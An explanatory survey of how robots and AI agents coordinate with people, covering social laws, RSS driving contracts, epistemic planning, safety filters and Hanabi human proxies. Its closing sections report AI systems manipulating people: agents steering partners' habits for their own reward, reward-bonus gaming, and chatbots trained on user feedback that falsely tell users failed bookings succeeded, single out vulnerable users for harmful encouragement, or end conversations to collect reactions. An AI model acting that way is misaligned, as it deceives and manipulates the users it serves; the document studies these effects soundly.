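*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) develops a general theory of such rules for robots with different programmers. If one programmer controlled every robot, nobody else could add one without reprogramming the rest. Robots that had to negotiate every encounter might spend most of their time negotiating. A social law is a compromise between central control and constant negotiation. It forbids some actions in advance, so each programmer can rely on the others' robots not to take them. The paper's simplest example is a law that every robot keeps to the right of the path.

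Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in any situation where φ is true. For the doorway, the law might contain the pair

(go, "the other party arrived first and is not yet through").

If a law requires whoever arrives second at a doorway to wait, every remaining combination of actions is safe, but both parties may still wait forever. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore call a law useful only if each party can plan a way to reach its goals that works whatever the others do within the law. The doorway law becomes useful if it also forbids the first arrival from waiting and includes a rule for ties.

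Now the doorway always clears, but the parties have lost some options. A person who arrives first can't stop to tie a shoelace, or let a robot with a heavy load go ahead. Shoham and Tennenholtz show how large this loss can be with two traffic laws for robots on an n × n grid. One law makes every robot follow the same winding loop through all the squares. The robots never collide, but on a 100 × 100 grid, a robot going to the square just behind it must take 9,999 steps.

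Their other law requires robots that can see one square ahead. It sets up one-way streets. At junctions, the first robot to arrive goes first, and robots on the columns have priority if there is a tie. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a trip that would take a robot t steps on an empty grid takes about t + 2n steps, so a trip of length n takes about three times as long. The robots can still choose their own routes.

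Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, suggest choosing the useful law that restricts agents least, because this leaves them freer to adjust when their goals or abilities change. Fernandez, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, compare laws by the reward each agent can expect, including when actions have uncertain results. E is the highest reward an agent could expect if all the others followed a default, such as standing still. A law is α-robust if each agent still gets at least α · E when all of them plan as though they were alone.

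Suppose one law makes the delivery robot creep through doorways. It makes 12 trips an hour both alone and with others around, so α = 1. Under a looser law, it makes 30 trips an hour alone and 24 with others around, so α = 0.8. The strict law is more robust, but the looser one guarantees twice as many trips.

Later logical work separates a law's purpose from its restrictions. *I Would If I Could* (2026) treats a social law as a pair (φ, η), where φ is a goal formula and η lists the forbidden actions. The goal can be a formula of alternating-time temporal logic, which describes what parties can bring about. For example,

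⟨⟨person⟩⟩ ◇ person through

means that the person has a strategy for getting through whatever the robot does. This is stronger than saying that the person will get through, because it doesn't depend on the robot being helpful within the law.

All these guarantees assume that everyone obeys the law. *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* describes robots that are supposed to return shared tools. If one designer's robot saves time by keeping them, the law-abiding robots fail at their own tasks. A person at a doorway may break the law without any such motive, because they have never heard of it, and nobody can program them to follow it.

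### Promises that depend on the other party

An assume-guarantee contract states what the system will do (the guarantee G) if the person behaves within certain limits (the assumption A).

Suppose the robot needs two seconds to clear the doorway, and its designer assumes that people walk no faster than 2 m/s. A person can then cover at most 4 metres while the robot is in the doorway. If the robot enters only when nobody is within 4 metres of the doorway, the designer can guarantee that it will never be in there with a person. A person running at 5 m/s could cover 10 metres, so the guarantee would no longer apply. The designer could assume 5 m/s instead, but in a busy building the robot might then never get to enter.

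If the contract is "if assumption A always holds, then guarantee G always holds", a person who breaks A by running tomorrow releases the robot from G today. It is better to require G for as long as A has held so far, and to add a weaker guarantee for when A fails, such as braking as hard as possible.

The best-known contract of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, a set of rules for self-driving cars. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology. They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to rule out a crash, so any guarantee has to assume something about the other drivers. RSS starts from five rules of common sense:

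1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see well.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

RSS turns the rule about the car in front into a minimum following distance:

d = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a. After that it brakes at b_r or harder, and the front car is assumed never to brake harder than b_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

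Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². If both cars are driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the distance is

7.5 + 0.09 + 81.92 − 39.06 = 50.45 metres.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake after its response time, until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the rear car then won't hit the front car, as long as the front car keeps to the assumption about braking and doesn't reverse.

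The same formula works for a robot that follows a person through the doorway. Suppose both move at 1 m/s, and the robot responds in 0.3 s, may accelerate at 0.5 m/s² and brakes at 1 m/s². If the person brakes at no more than 4 m/s², the robot has to stay at least 0.86 metres behind. But if the person turns round to fetch their keys, they break the assumption about reversing. RSS has a separate formula for parties who approach each other.

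### What is wrong with the following distance?

The rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance is 58.3 metres, about 8 metres more than the rear car has left. Setting b_f very high would avoid this, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still and keep 89.5 metres away. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

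Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, as part of a project funded by Intel, Mobileye's parent company. They found that it misses some crashes when the rear car has better brakes, a case the original proof leaves out.

For example, suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 10 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s². With no response delay, their stopping distances are 45 and 40 metres, so the formula requires a gap of only 5 metres. But the rear car is faster for the first two seconds and gains 10 metres in that time. With a gap of 6 metres, it would hit the front car, even though that gap satisfies the formula. Koopman and colleagues add a term for this case.

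They also calculate how the distance depends on grip and brakes. With both cars at 25 m/s and a response time of half a second, it ranges from 1.4 metres, when the rear car brakes very well and the front car badly, to 727 metres, when the rear car has almost no grip and the front car has plenty. A gap of 727 metres would be unacceptable on a dry summer road, so they suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, each with its own distance. The guarantee then depends on whether the car has recognised the right category, which is still uncertain.

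Hasuo lists further gaps: each of the many traffic situations needs its own rule, and sensors make mistakes. A car can also avoid collisions without reaching its destination. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the original RSS rules are necessary but not sufficient for a car that has to cross several lanes and pull over. An extension works backwards from the final stop to find what must be true before each lane change. This adds the progress condition that the following-distance rule lacks.

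### Signals, fairness and changing the habit

Suppose the robot slows near the doorway. The person may take this as an offer to go first, but the robot may only be recalculating its route. Specifications that mention only positions and speeds treat both cases alike. Hasuo makes a similar point about RSS, which ignores turn signals even though other drivers' responsibilities depend on them.

Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, show one way to write meanings down, using a function. It takes a pair of actions and a context, including who has authority and how attentive the person is, and returns how the interaction should be resolved. An attentive person might accept or reject an AI's suggestion, but the same suggestion might trigger a fallback if the person isn't paying attention. At the doorway, slowing down could count as an offer only if the person is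 looking at the robot. But the designer has to supply this function, and two strangers at a doorway may not share the designer's interpretation.

A specification can also be met in a way that is unfair to one party. If the person always waits and the robot always goes first, they never collide, both get through, and the score may be excellent. In the Overcooked experiments, people likewise learned to stay out of the way of agents that wouldn't adapt. A designer could require that the person do no more than half the waiting over a month. But an equal split would be wrong if the person is on crutches, or if the robot is carrying urgently needed medicine.

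*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) mentions methods that learn from data which party should deviate more from its preferred path. Such data can show who usually gives way, but not whether they should have to. Contracts raise the same problem, because what a contract assumes about people also affects who is blamed. Under RSS, a car that follows the rules isn't responsible for a crash. A person who breaks a robot's assumption by running through a doorway may therefore be held responsible, even though they never saw the contract's terms.

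Finally, the person may want to change the habit. Suppose they have let the robot go first for months and would now like to go first themselves. None of the conditions so far requires the robot to go along with this. A designer could add one:

⟨⟨person⟩⟩ ◇ □ person goes first,

which means that the person has a way to establish the new order for good, whatever the robot does. In *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022), a robot that met people head-on did something similar within a single encounter. It started with a bias towards one side, but quickly switched when the person moved the other way.

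For a habit, the designer also has to decide how many times the person must insist before the robot changes. If once is enough, a single absent-minded step could undo a routine that both relied on. If it takes twenty times, most people would probably give up and keep waiting.

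## What can be proved about it, and what can only be tested?

Once a designer has written down what a person and a robot must achieve at a doorway, testing and proof are two ways to check whether they will achieve it. Testing covers only the runs that somebody tries. A robot that makes 1,000 crossings without a collision could still have a true collision rate of 0.3%, because a robot with that rate has about a 5% chance of making 1,000 crossings without one. A proof covers every run that its assumptions allow, but it requires an assumption about what the person will do. The simplest is that all the parties plan in the same way.

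### One person's plan for two

Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, start with the example of Anne, who is going on holiday and wants her friend Bob to be able to get into her apartment. She could leave the key under the doormat and expect Bob to let himself in with it. Every step is physically possible, but Bob won't know the key is there. If Anne also calls to tell him, the plan works, because whoever has to take the next step will know that it leads to success.

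Engesser and colleagues call a plan with this property implicitly coordinated. A set of slides by Bolander (2024), *Implicit coordination for epistemic planning and human-robot collaboration*, writes the property as a single formula. For Anne's plan, it is

K_A((hide key)) K_A((call Bob)) K_B((take key)) K_B((open door)) Bob is inside.

K_A means "Anne knows that", K_B means "Bob knows that", and ((take key)) means "taking the key is possible, and afterwards it will be true that". Without the call, Bob doesn't know that he can take the key, so the formula is false. To notice this, Anne has to take Bob's perspective and consider every situation he can't tell apart from the real one, including one where there is nothing under the mat.

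Anne and Bob have no agreed plan, even with the phone call, because she only tells him where the key is and leaves him to work out the rest.

### Lazy and eager agents

Two agents can each have a sound plan of this kind and still fail, because the plans may differ. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a chess piece in the middle of a row of five cells. The goal is to get the piece to either end. Agent L can only move it left, and agent R can only move it right, one cell at a time. Both agents see everything, and each works out a policy for both that is certain to reach the goal.

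Suppose both agents are lazy, meaning that each prefers plans in which the other does the work. L plans for R to move the piece right, and R plans for L to move it left. Either plan would succeed if both agents followed it, but each waits for the other, so they deadlock.

Eager agents prefer plans in which they act themselves, so somebody always moves. But L may keep moving the piece to cell 2 while R keeps moving it back to cell 3. This endless interference can happen even though each agent is following a policy that would succeed if the other followed it too.

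An optimally eager agent considers only the plans with the fewest moves and, among those, prefers one in which it acts. At first both ends are two moves away, so both agents try to move the piece. If L moves it to cell 2 first, the left end is one move away and the right end is three, so R waits and L finishes.

Bolander and colleagues prove that optimally eager agents always succeed if they all observe the same things, as long as the task is solvable and each agent's policy covers every situation that could come up. Agents with the same observations agree on how many moves remain in the worst case. Every move lowers that number by at least one, and some agent is always willing to make the next move.

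### When the agents know different things

Suppose the piece is in cell 3, but L thinks it could be in 3 or 4, and R thinks it could be in 2 or 3. L counts up to three moves for going left and up to two for going right, and R counts the reverse. Each prefers the plan in which the other makes all the moves, so they deadlock even though neither is lazy. Bolander and colleagues solve this by counting each move from the perspective of the agent who makes it. Both agents then count up to three moves in either direction, and eagerness breaks the tie.

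Another version has no such solution. Both agents see the piece and both ends are goals, but L knows only about the left end and R only about the right. The only plan L can be sure of is to go left, and the only one R can be sure of is to go right. They can undo each other's moves forever, and changing their preferences wouldn't help, because each has only one plan to choose. So for any group of two or more agents, whatever their types, there is a solvable task in which they can fail.

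The agents could avoid this failure if L could announce that the left end is a goal. R might also infer this from L's behaviour, since L would be unlikely to start moving left without a reason. Bolander sketches a method for drawing such inferences in this example, as work in progress.

Nebel's *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty* works through a similar case with two robots on a small map. One robot knows that the other is heading for one of two cells. The other could have gone straight to the first cell but moves aside instead, so it must be heading for the second. Both robots can reach their destinations if they use this inference, but neither can find a plan that is certain to work without it.

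The inference is valid only if the robots always take the shortest path. A person may step aside to answer the phone, and a robot that takes this as a clue to where they are heading could block their way. Nebel also points out that all the agents have to reason at the same level, because a signal works only if the other party recognises it as one.

### Robots that have to get past each other

*Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) applies these ideas to robots on a map of connected places. Each place holds one robot, and only one robot moves at a time. The robots share the goal of getting every robot to its destination, and they replan whenever another robot makes an unexpected move.

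If every robot knows all the destinations, optimally eager robots always succeed. But finding a shortest plan for many robots is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and the robots may have to repeat the search after every move.

Robots can avoid going in circles by being what Nebel and colleagues call conservative. When a conservative robot replans, it goes back to the starting arrangement and looks for a plan that begins with all the moves made so far and never repeats an arrangement. The robots may still take a very long time. In one example, each robot is one step from its destination. Ten robots could finish in ten moves, but in an unlucky order they could pass through about a thousand arrangements first.

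The problem becomes harder if each robot knows only its own destination and a list of possible ones for the others. Robots that have arrived can announce it, after which they have to stay where they are. These are the results for solvable cases:

| Robots | All destinations known | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy | can deadlock | can deadlock |
| Eager | can go in circles | can go in circles |
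| Optimally eager | always arrive | can go in circles |
| Conservative and eager | always arrive, but may need exponentially many moves | always arrive, but may need exponentially many moves |
| Conservative and optimally eager | always arrive | always arrive, within a polynomial number of moves |

The last row doesn't contradict the result that every group of agents fails at some solvable task, because that result covers a much wider range of tasks and its agents act only on the current situation, whereas conservative robots remember every move.

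With private destinations, even deciding whether a plan of a given length exists is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as the NP-hard problem above. The number of robots matters most. With c robots and n places, Nebel and colleagues' method takes on the order of n^(c² + c) steps. On a map with 100 places, that is 10¹² steps for two robots and 10²⁴ for three. These are upper limits, and planning for one robot and one person in a small building is probably manageable. But the rapid growth in steps is a good reason to discuss the plan beforehand if the parties can.

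A designer can make a robot conservative and optimally eager, but the theorem requires every agent to be both, including the people. People don't replan from the starting arrangement with every past move in mind, as a conservative agent does, and many hold back out of politeness, so they act like lazy agents.

### Safe against a model of the person

A designer can instead describe how people behave and prove that the system is safe with anyone who fits the description. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle do this in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) for a car that follows another along a single lane. The driver chooses the acceleration, and an assistance system can warn the driver or brake.

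Their driver is itself a simulation. It uses ACT-R, a general psychological model of perception, memory and action that works in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. At each step, the simulated driver changes the acceleration by

k₁ · Δh + k₂ · (h − h*) · Δt.

Here h is the time headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed, and Δh is its change over the time step Δt. The driver would like the headway to be h*, and k₁ and k₂ set how strongly they react. The researchers then proceed in three stages:

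1. **Learning.** An algorithm called L* gives the simulated driver many sequences of headways, each at one of four levels, and records the reactions. It treats two histories as the same state if the driver reacts identically to everything that the algorithm tries next. It then compares its model with the driver on random sequences and corrects the model wherever they differ. The final model is a finite automaton with 13 states. Each state has one transition for each level of headway, which makes 52.
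2. **Building a game.** The researchers combine this automaton with models of the two cars and of sensor errors. The assistance system is one player. The driver, the car in front and the sensor errors together act as its opponent.
3. **Solving the game.** A program called UPPAAL looks for a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does within the model. If it finds one, the strategy is a controller that meets the specification by construction.

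The main requirement was that the car behind never passes the car in front before reaching its destination. The controller leaves the driver alone while there is plenty of room, gives a hint when the headway or the time to a collision gets short, and brakes when either becomes critical.

The guarantee holds if the driver behaves like the automaton. But the automaton only approximates the simulation, which itself only approximates people. The automaton also always reacts the same way to the same history, which no real driver does. Hajnorouzi and colleagues suggest improving the automaton by running the controller with the full simulated driver and feeding any failures back to the learning algorithm. They didn't do this in the study, and they haven't yet tested the controller with real drivers.

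Their published example run includes three steps at which the controller should accept the driver's choice, but in two of them the car's acceleration differs from the one the driver chose. This may only mean that the program recorded the two values at different moments.

### Putting a probability on failure

A requirement that something must never happen can be too strict when people are involved. In probabilistic model checking, the designer assigns probabilities to uncertain events and asks how likely a failure is (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, *Probabilistic Model Checking*, 2025). For example, the designer might require that the probability of a server taking more than one second to respond is at most 0.02. A program then checks whether the model meets this requirement, usually by calculating over all the model's states.

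In the chess piece example, suppose both agents are eager and chance decides who moves next. After every two moves, the piece is either at one end or back in the middle, with equal probability. It therefore reaches an end with probability 1, although an endless run is still possible. This takes four moves on average, and the chance that it takes more than ten is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

However, the agents may tend to take turns. Let a be the probability that whoever didn't make the last move makes the next one. The piece is then back in the middle after two moves with probability a, and the average number of moves is 2/(1 − a):

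| Chance that the other agent moves next | Average number of moves | Chance of needing more than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 59% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 95% |
| 1 | never finishes | 100% |

A designer who assumed the first row would be badly wrong about two polite people. One remedy is to give the program a range for a instead of a single number. If the range is 0.5 to 0.9, the worst case is an average of 20 moves. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe models that allow for this kind of uncertainty, and others that leave some choices completely open and calculate the worst case.

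The survey includes several models of people. One study used clinical records to model how diabetes patients use insulin pumps, then calculated how different patterns of use affect blood sugar. Another designed driver assistance around a model of a driver built in the ACT-R cognitive architecture. In a long-term project with mobile robots in offices and care homes, the robots ran such calculations themselves and repeated them as their maps changed. A robot could also recalculate when people's habits change, but it would first have to detect the change.

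### Filters and monitors

A safety filter is a program that checks each action just before it happens and changes any that would make an accident unavoidable. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for people driving in a realistic racing simulator. The filter relies on a function V, which estimates the smallest margin the car would have from now on if it were driven as well as possible. The margin is the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. If V is negative, not even perfect driving can prevent an accident.

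A conventional "last-resort" filter leaves the driver alone until V reaches zero and then takes over completely. Oh and colleagues instead choose, at every moment, the steering, throttle and brake settings u that are closest to the driver's own and satisfy

Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x),

where Q(x, u) is the smallest margin that the best possible driving would leave after action u in situation x, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If V is 10 metres and γ is 0.9, the next action has to preserve at least 9 metres, the one after that at least 8.1, and so on. The margin can shrink, but it can't become negative.

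In their experiment, 83 people drove with this filter, a last-resort filter or no filter. Those with the new filter drove more safely and were more satisfied than those with no filter, and didn't feel less in control. The new filter also gave people a greater sense of control and more comfort than the last-resort filter, and was at least as good at preventing failures.

This filter can override whatever the driver does, so it needs no model of the driver's habits, but V must be correct. A neural network learned V from 12.8 million simulator steps. Oh and colleagues rely on the filter's very low failure rate in practice instead of proving that the network is correct.

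At a doorway, a filter can restrict the robot's movements but not the person's, so it has to be based on an assumption about what the person might do. If that assumption is always the worst case, the robot may hardly ever move. Oh and colleagues mention filters that adjust the assumption to how uncertain the robot currently is about the person.

For example, the robot at the doorway assumed that people walk no faster than 2 m/s, so it could enter if nobody was within 4 metres. Suppose it also predicts the person's next step, and is right 95% of the time if its model is correct. If mistakes are independent, the chance of three in a row is then 1 in 8,000. After three mistakes in a row, a monitor could make the robot assume a speed of 5 m/s and keep out unless the nearest person is at least 10 metres away.

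This kind of monitor can respond only after the person has done something the model didn't predict, which may be too late if that first unexpected action is to start running. A robot whose fallback is to wait whenever it is unsure can also behave like a lazy agent, and if the person waits too, they deadlock. The designer therefore has to show that the fallback keeps the pair safe and lets them make progress.

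Even with a filter and a monitor, a proof about the doorway applies only to people whose behavior fits its assumptions, and the robot itself may change how people behave. If people learn that it always stops for them, they may begin to step out in front of it at distances the designer never considered. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer apply to them. Learning a new model of a person helps only if their habits stay stable long enough to be learned, and no learning method can do well with every partner who adapts.

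### Programs that stand in for people

Testing whether people fit a model takes experiments, but experiments with people are slow, expensive and impossible to repeat exactly. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) therefore offer human proxies for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2).

The researchers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They first trained a neural network to predict a player's next action from everything the player had seen and done so far in the game. After each pass through the data, they had the network play 5,000 games with itself and kept the version with the highest average score.

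A clone like this plays badly in situations that rarely come up in the records. The researchers therefore trained it further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone:

loss = (1 − λ) · self-play loss + λ · KL(clone, proxy).

This is a form of human-regularised training, in which λ sets the weight given to distance from the clone. It produced four proxies, two for each number of players.

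Participants register their experiment in advance and then get 1,000 games over the internet in which to test their agent with the proxies. The proxies stay on the researchers' server so that nobody can train an agent specially for them. Participants may train their agents on 3,079 of the human games. An optional second part of the challenge scores how well an agent predicts people's moves in games it hasn't seen.

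Dizdarević and colleagues tested several existing methods, including an agent based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that current methods had great difficulty. Later results from Chirra and colleagues are more encouraging, because their hybrid scored less than three points lower with the two-player proxies than with a copy of itself.

### Do the proxies play like people?

Dizdarević and colleagues tested their proxies in three ways. They paired the proxies with the original clones, measured how well the proxies predict human moves in new games, and compared the proxies' play with the records on two statistics: how much players know about a card when they play it, and how readily they give hints. They report that the proxies play better than the clones and still behave like people.

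A proxy could pass all three checks and still have lost some human conventions. For example, people sometimes play a card straight after a colour hint to a different card, as in the finesse. These plays are so rare that a proxy that never made them would have nearly the same averages as one that did, and the clone might not reveal the loss if it had never learned them either. Comparing the convention gap for just these plays would be a much more sensitive test, because Fukushima and Puphal found that the gap was more than twice as large for them as for people's play overall.

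The records may also give too favourable a picture of human play. The lowest score among the two-player games that the researchers released is 13, so the sample contains no games lost on the third life, which count as zero. Its average is 23.37. Fukushima and Puphal's sample from the same website included such games and averaged 18.52. If the full collection resembles the released part, the proxies were trained on few examples of how people play when a game is going wrong.

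The choice of stand-in can reverse the ranking of two agents. According to Dizdarević and colleagues, all their games follow the H-Group conventions, although players mix and adapt these freely. The Hanabi community's hand-written bot follows the same system more strictly. Chirra and colleagues found that level 4 of off-belief learning did slightly better than the programs Claude Fable 5.1 wrote from the manual when paired with the proxies, but far worse when paired with the hand-written bot. Real players from this community probably fall somewhere between the two stand-ins, but the results don't show where.

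Clones can also make an agent look worse than it would with people. Agents trained by other-play scored almost twice as many points with members of a board game club as with an earlier human proxy. The agents in the two tests weren't identical, and the club members may have had different conventions from the players in the records. Still, people can notice during a game that their partner's hints don't mean what they expected, and a clone can do this only if its training data contain similar misunderstandings.

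The AH2AC2 proxies take account of everything that has happened in the current game, so they can react somewhat to an unusual partner. But their networks don't change during testing, and they start every game afresh. The 1,000 games therefore give a precise average for first encounters with two artificial partners, but they can't show what a person would do in a tenth game after misunderstanding the same agent in the first nine. To find that out, researchers need the same people to play with the agent repeatedly.

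## Can an AI partner steer a person's habits?

Repeated play also gives an agent time to change the person. An agent's reward usually depends on what the pair achieves together, regardless of which of them changed to achieve it. Suppose the person's policy h depends on what the agent's policy π has done in earlier rounds. When training adjusts π, the expected joint return J changes by

dJ/dπ = ∂J/∂π + (∂J/∂h) · (dh/dπ).

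The first term is what the agent gains by adapting better to the person as they are, and the second is what it gains by changing them. Training follows the sum and gives the first term no extra weight. The second term is zero if the training partners never change, but many methods for mutual adaptation deliberately use partners who do.

### A patient robot in a kitchen

Suppose a person and a robot make soup together for 30 rounds. One has to cook and the other has to plate, and they don't talk. The designer rewards the robot for the number of soups. The robot is the faster cook, but the person enjoys cooking and dislikes plating:

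| | Soups (the robot's reward) | Worth to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooks, robot plates | 2 | 2 |
| Robot cooks, person plates | 3 | 1 |
| Both do the same job | 0 | 0 |

The person has always cooked, and will switch to plating only after four failed rounds in a row. If the robot adapts and plates, it and the person each earn 60 over the 30 rounds. If the robot keeps cooking, it earns nothing for four rounds and 3 in each of the other 26, for a total of 78, while the person earns 26.

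If the game has no fixed end and later rewards count for less, by a factor of γ per round, insisting pays off when

γᵏ > 2/3,

where k is the number of failed rounds before the person gives in.

| Failed rounds before the person gives in | The robot insists if γ is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.96 |

A less patient robot therefore adapts to stubborn people and steers accommodating ones. The problem comes from how the designer defined the reward. If the reward were the sum of both columns, each routine would be worth 4, and the robot would have no reason to waste four rounds.

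### Cars that plan around drivers' reactions

Researchers first built this kind of influence on purpose. Self-driving cars used to predict where other drivers would go and then stay out of their way, which made them overly defensive. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, had the car take into account how a driver would react to each of its possible moves. They assume that the driver acts to maximize a reward, which Sadigh and colleagues write as

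r_H = w · φ(x, u_R, u_H).

Here φ lists features of the traffic situation x and of both cars' actions, and the weights w are inferred from how people drive. The autonomous car picks the action u_R that maximizes its own reward, given the driver's predicted response to it.

The car found several ways to influence drivers, though nobody had programmed it with any signals. It merged in front of a person to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. The intersection example shows that planning to influence people can also produce courteous behavior. A user study suggested that the car could produce the reactions it planned for.

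A later version, in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also probes drivers to learn about them, for example by inching forward at an intersection to see whether they yield. In simulations in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that only observes the driver stuck behind it infers that the driver wants to go no faster than the car is going. A car that probes can estimate the driver's preferred speed, and if this is above a cutoff such as 23 m/s, it brakes in front of the driver until they change lanes.

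These effects last for one manoeuvre, and a driver who changes lanes once hasn't formed a new habit. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* also describes the planner as approximating a leader–follower game with the car as leader. This model leaves out drivers who refuse to yield because they expect the car to give way.

### Learning influence from recorded games

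Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent to learn to influence people without a formula for how people behave. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, here of pairs of people playing Overcooked. In 20 games both players followed the usual rules. In five, one player also earned a small reward, which the other didn't know about, for moving ingredients to the counters.

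In one kitchen, Hong and colleagues then made a soup worth double if the person delivered it. The agent learned to leave a plate on the counter near the person and then fetch ingredients. In one game, the person dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Nobody in the recordings had used a plate this way. But some players had picked up a plate by mistake and left it on a counter, and others had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. The algorithm gives a high value to situations that led to a reward, so it could combine these two actions.

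A second agent also estimated the person's current strategy from their recent moves. Soups made only of tomatoes were now worth double, and the agent blocked the way to the onions until the person seemed to be heading for the tomatoes. Ten people tested all the agents, with 30 games of 400 time steps for each combination of agent and kitchen. Both new agents scored higher than agents that imitated the recordings.

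Hong and colleagues point out that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100. That is weak evidence of influence, since every game starts with empty pots and people also get better with practice. For a stronger check, they paired the second agent and each of its rivals with a program that always fetched onions, and the agents all scored about the same. So the second agent's advantage with people depended on how people responded to it. But "long-term influence" here means influence for the rest of one game, and the study doesn't show whether anyone still avoided onions the next day.

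### Steering a team towards a better routine

*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, May 2026) presents the most recent version of the idea, Influence-Based Team Steering. The method trains five artificial teams, then trains an agent that tries to move any new team towards the better ones.

While the teams train, each agent earns a bonus for making a teammate's useful next step more likely. The algorithm picks out the action that should change the shared situation most, then estimates the chance that the teammate takes it within four steps. The bonus is

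max(chance given the situation and my action − chance given the situation alone, 0).

If putting an onion on the counter raises the chance of the teammate's next step from 20% to 50%, the influence bonus is 0.3 before scaling. Sheng and Paleja also tried simply rewarding handovers. In a three-agent kitchen called Pipeline, this approach scored 48 on average, compared with 105 with no bonus and 156 with the influence bonus. They say some of the agents rewarded for handovers just passed items back and forth.

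The final agent watches the last 20 steps and estimates the probability p(m) that the current team is playing like team m. If S(m) is how well team m scored, on a scale from 0 to 1, the current quality of play is

Q = Σ p(m) · S(m),

and the agent earns a steering bonus whenever Q is higher ten steps later. The bonus ignores falls in Q, so in principle an agent could earn it again and again by letting the team slip and recover. Sheng and Paleja keep it small compared with the reward for soups.

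Thirty people tested the agent, ten of them alone with it and 20 in pairs, so that the team had two people and one machine. They couldn't talk and knew nothing about how the machine worked. Each team played three kitchens with this agent and with two others trained for varied partners, MEP and GAMMA. The new agent did significantly better in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size:

| | Team steering | MEP | GAMMA |
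|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251 | 217 (p = 0.039) | 174 (p = 0.0039) |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479 | 435 (p = 0.035) | 423 (p = 0.035) |

The p-value of 0.0039 is the smallest this test can produce with ten participants after correction, so all ten must have scored higher than they did with GAMMA. The other three results would not remain significant after a correction for all twelve comparisons in the study.

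The study doesn't show that the agent steered anyone. It compared scores but didn't measure whether people changed their routines, and no one played with a version of the agent that lacked only the steering bonus. Participants still trusted machine teammates less than human ones. Sheng and Paleja warn that such agents could disrupt coordination between people, or put the score ahead of what users want.

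### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Chatbots are another case where a reward can depend on how people respond. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the models learned to tell users that the booking had worked, because users couldn't see the error and rated that reply well. In simulated therapy, only 2% of users rewarded the models for encouraging harmful behaviour. The models learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else.

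Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which about one message in a thousand received, and tested it with real users. With the strongest version, hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation and the model had learned to end conversations. The model exploited a habit people already had, but the study doesn't show that it gave them a new one.

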